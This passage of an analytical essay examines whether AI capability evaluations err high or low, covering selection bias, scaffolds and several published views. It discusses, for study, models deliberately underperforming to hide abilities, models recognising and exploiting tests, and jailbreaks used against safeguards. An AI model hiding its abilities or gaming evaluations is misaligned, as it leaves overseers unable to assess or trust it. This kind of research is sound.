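Of the nine estimates for skilled users, five were too low or probably too low, and only one was too high. All four estimates of how much a model would help ordinary users were too high (the fifth row on ordinary use concerns misbehaviour, not ability). If the direction of an error were unrelated to the type of user, ten errors would split this cleanly between the two groups about 5% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but the ten errors are not a random sample, and two of the four overestimates for ordinary users are people's forecasts, not test scores.

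Half of the pattern follows almost from the definition. The most that anyone can get from a model is the best result across all methods of using it, and the tester's method is one of them:

best result over all methods ≥ result with the tester's method

A sound test score can't exceed the best the model can do on the same task, so learning that a score fell short tells us little unless we also learn by how much. A score can overstate or understate what the model does in ordinary use, because the average user may get better or worse results than the tester.

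AISI's tests on networks without defenders are an exception to the pattern. The relevant user was a skilled attacker, yet the results overstated how well the models could attack well-secured companies.

This suggests that whether a test overstates or understates what a model can do depends more on what the test leaves out than on who the user is. An estimate comes out too low if the test omits help that users will have, such as a better scaffold or more tokens. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, which a person could have dealt with. Leaving out obstacles, such as a security team or a patient who forgets to mention a symptom, makes the estimate too high. Skilled users tend to have more help than the testers, and ordinary users tend to meet more obstacles, so estimates are mostly too low for skilled users and too high for ordinary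 ones.

Expertise in a subject isn't enough to make someone a skilled user of a model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. Anyone who expected doctors with GPT-4 to do as well as GPT-4 alone would have overestimated their score by 14 points.

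A follow-up trial used the same cases and marking scheme as the first but changed the procedure. The doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy reached 82 to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Some of the improvement over the first trial may be chance, but the result suggests that a test's overstatement of how well a model performs in ordinary use can shrink without any change to the model.

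Other cases fit the pattern poorly or not at all. On two of four biology tests, novices with models did at least as well as the models alone, so the models' scores did not overstate what those novices would achieve. Anthropic's high estimate of Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits held up. GPT-4's bar exam percentile was wrong because of the comparison group, not how anyone used the model. METR's horizons for the best models of early 2026 were probably too high for METR's own tasks, but may have been too low for a user with a much larger token budget.

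A rival explanation for several of the understatements is that people credit the model with work that its scaffold did. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a system around a very small model to find planted flaws in a program. The full system found all nine flaws. Without the system's hand-written parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm with a crash, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. They also cite a comparison in which the same model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

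In the GPT-5 case this doesn't change the direction of the error, because the aim was to estimate what attackers could do with the whole system. The distinction between model and scaffold matters more to a government that wants to restrict a model. If the scaffold works nearly as well with another model, the restriction will achieve less than the government expects.

Sometimes the estimate and the later evidence concern different models. In December 2024 the blogger thezvi complained, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that most of the tests in OpenAI's system card for o1 were not run on the version it released. The same problem weakens the evidence from both intrusions, where the model that did most of the hacking was not the one in the system card.

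### Why the record is not a fair sample

The table includes only cases where someone published later evidence, and the chance of that happening depends on whether the evaluation overstated or understated ability. We therefore can't conclude from the table's five understatements and six overstatements that evaluations err about equally in each direction.

If a test before release understated the most a model can do, a single later success can show it. An overstatement is harder to prove, because its defenders can always blame later failures on weak effort. So even if tests overstated and understated what skilled users can do with a model equally often, most of the errors on record would be understatements.

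Usually, someone has to pay for a slow, expensive trial to discover that tests overstated a model's usefulness to ordinary users. But a trial can also show that tests understated it, so the four overstatements for ordinary users are harder to dismiss as a product of selection. Selection could still affect them, because researchers probably run more trials where they already suspect a gap, and a finding that AI slowed programmers down attracts more attention than a finding that it saved the expected amount of time.

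The people who publish also have interests in what the results show. A company that sells a scaffold benefits from showing that the scaffold brought out abilities the developer had missed, and a sceptic is more likely to write up a disappointing scan than a good one. A developer may want high scores for programming and low ones for weapons. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that developers leave much of what they know about their models' performance in internal evaluations undisclosed. According to Kapoor and colleagues, long real-world demonstrations are often written up only by the people who ran them, with little independent checking.

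A developer's interests can also change with circumstances. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them too. Two months earlier, it had presented Mythos Preview as a leap in the ability to find flaws. Both statements can be true, since they concern different models and different flaws, but each suited the company at the time.

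Some understatements also stay hidden. Attackers who get more from a model than its developer expected have good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its own service, and it could not have watched them in the same way had they run a model with published weights. Researchers also have little reason to return to an old model once a better one is out, so nobody may ever learn how much the old one could have done.

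### Correcting for what goes unseen

Suppose that 100 evaluations are wrong, 50 in each direction. Later evidence exposes 40% of the understatements but only 10% of the overstatements. The record will then contain 20 understatements and 5 overstatements, and someone who counts cases will conclude that four out of five errors are downward. To recover the true odds of an understatement, we multiply the recorded odds by the ratio of the detection rates:

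true odds = recorded odds × (detection rate for overstatements / detection rate for understatements)

In the example, this gives (20 / 5) × (0.10 / 0.40) = 1, the even split we started with. If we reverse the detection rates, the same 100 evaluations leave a record of 5 understatements and 20 overstatements, and we would wrongly conclude that overstatement is more common.

We can also hold the record fixed and ask what different detection rates would imply. The last column here uses the five understatements and six overstatements of ability in the table of cases:

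| Understatements exposed | Overstatements exposed | True odds, low to high, from a record of 20 to 5 | True odds, low to high, from a record of 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 10% | 40% | 16 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

Because nobody knows the real detection rates, the cases are compatible with nearly five overstatements for every understatement, or with more than three understatements for every overstatement. These ratios don't yet allow for chance in a sample of eleven.

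How often understatements and overstatements come to light also depends on what a test was meant to estimate. If it was the most a skilled user can get from a model, understatements almost certainly come to light more often than overstatements, so a raw count exaggerates the share of errors that are understatements. If it was performance in ordinary use, the two rates should be closer together, though both are probably low.

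Evaluations that were about right are the least likely to appear in the record. Suppose 100 evaluations were wrong and 300 were about right, and that 25% of the first group and 1% of the second lead to a publication. The record will then have 25 errors and 3 confirmations, so errors will make up 89% of the published cases but only 25% of all evaluations. Large errors are also easier to notice than small ones, so the typical published error is larger than the typical error overall.

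Planned comparisons avoid most of these problems. METR's revision gave new estimates for a list of models, whichever way they moved, and OpenAI decided, before it knew the results, to score its forecasts. In both cases, an overestimate was about as likely to come to light as an underestimate. METR's estimates showed no clear bias in either direction, while OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were more often too low. Neither comparison measures what attackers can do, but the same approach could. An outside body could list every dangerous-capability evaluation that developers publish in a year, draw 20 at random and pay skilled teams to try to beat each result.

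### Four views of which way tests err

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower but not upper bounds on what a model can do. They think evaluations can still assess some misuse risks if testers put in enough effort, but can't reliably forecast what future models will do.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the view that tests give only a lower bound on ability a commonplace, and proves a version of it. Suppose a tester shows a model photographs of two similar mushrooms. A model that can't tell them apart must give the same answer for both, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice. But a model that can tell them apart can also give the same answer for both, and if it imitates the weaker model exactly, no further questioning will distinguish the two models.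 Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. The proof shows only that such concealment is possible. It also covers only the ability to tell things apart, which may be necessary for a task but is not enough to complete it.

The understatements in the table fit the lower-bound view, but missing prompts, small budgets and plain scaffolds were enough to produce them even if no model hid its abilities. The overstatements fit less well, because a score gives a lower bound only for the same task under similar conditions, and only if the grading is sound. A model's score on medical cases does not set a lower bound on how often the public will reach the right diagnosis with its help, nor does a SWE-bench score set one on the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

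Evaluations can also give upper limits for ordinary use, because a trial estimates a range for the average result, as Active Site's did for novices. Such a limit does not apply to the most talented novice, whose result is the one that matters for some threats.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out conditions under which elicitation could support an upper bound even for attackers. The testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A red team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The conditions of use must also stay fixed, since a better scaffold would outdate the result. A developer can deal with this by repeating the tests, but if it has published the weights, it would need testers who could match the whole machine-learning research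 community.

The model must also not be holding back. One remedy is to train it further on tasks like those in the test. Redwood Research expects this to remove deliberate underperformance if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and gets lower scores as a result. The remedy fails when graders can't tell the model's best work from a weaker attempt. Mahran's proof does not rule it out, because the proof covers only concealment that survives such training.

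None of the reassuring estimates in the table clearly met all these conditions. Anthropic's missing prompts, OpenAI's plainer scaffold and AISI's token cap all left the testers weaker than a skilled attacker. At Hugging Face, the attackers were hundreds of cooperating agents rather than people, whose role testers could have played. The table therefore doesn't refute Redwood Research's argument, but it shows that testers have often not met the conditions.

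*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that benchmarks mainly overstate usefulness. It reports a gap between scores and usefulness across 28 deployments in fields such as education, healthcare and software. One was a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal validation but missed 67% of cases. The paper blames poor metrics, averages that hide failures for particular groups, and one-time tests that ignore whether people keep their own skills. The trials in the table share this last problem. They measured what people did while they had a model, not what they could do afterwards without one, so even a good result might overstate the lasting benefit.

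The table supports Mondal and Bhardwaj on ordinary use, where every estimate of ability was too high. But 28 documented gaps can't show that overstatement is the main error, because a hospital where the software worked as expected rarely becomes a case study. Also, several of the systems, including the sepsis model, are not generative AI, so their failures provide little evidence about language models.

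Bengio and colleagues hold that tests err in both directions. They write that good results before release often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, but that dangerous abilities could go undetected because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. This view fits the table better than the other three, partly because it is less specific and would fit any record with errors in both directions. It becomes testable only if we take it to predict that tests will overstate usefulness and understate danger. The clearest exception to that prediction in the table is AISI's set of undefended networks.

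### Papers that test old models

Many claims about what AI can't do come from academic papers that test models after release. The table leaves these papers out because they aren't pre-deployment evaluations, but they can mislead readers in a similar way. *Frontier Lag* identified 18,574 papers, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026, that tested language models on applied tasks in areas such as medicine, law and programming. It used Epoch AI's index of general ability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test.

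In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier on this index. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, the best model in a paper was most often still GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18% of the papers with usable full text gave the date of the test, so the auditors assumed that the other tests were run 180 days before publication. With other assumptions, the median gap ranged from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

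Many papers also give too little detail about how the researchers ran the model. Only 21% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. Small losses from such settings can compound. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of its performance. If each reduces it by 10%, the model keeps about 39%. Real settings interact, so this is only an illustration.

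The auditors estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested, so readers are likely to miss these limits. Someone who reads "AI fails at this task" in such an abstract may underestimate current models. But *Frontier Lag* warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". The auditors did not repeat the experiments with newer models, some of which might fail in the same way.

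The audit also checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, as they might if critics chose easy targets. It found no sign of this. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. This comparison would not reveal whether researchers who expected a model to fail used worse prompts.

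Publication delays also distort the record. A demonstration that a model can do more than its developer reported may appear within days, while a trial of ordinary users, such as the Oxford study of medical chatbots, often takes a year or more. As a result, evidence that tests understated what models can do often concerns newer models than evidence that tests overstated it.
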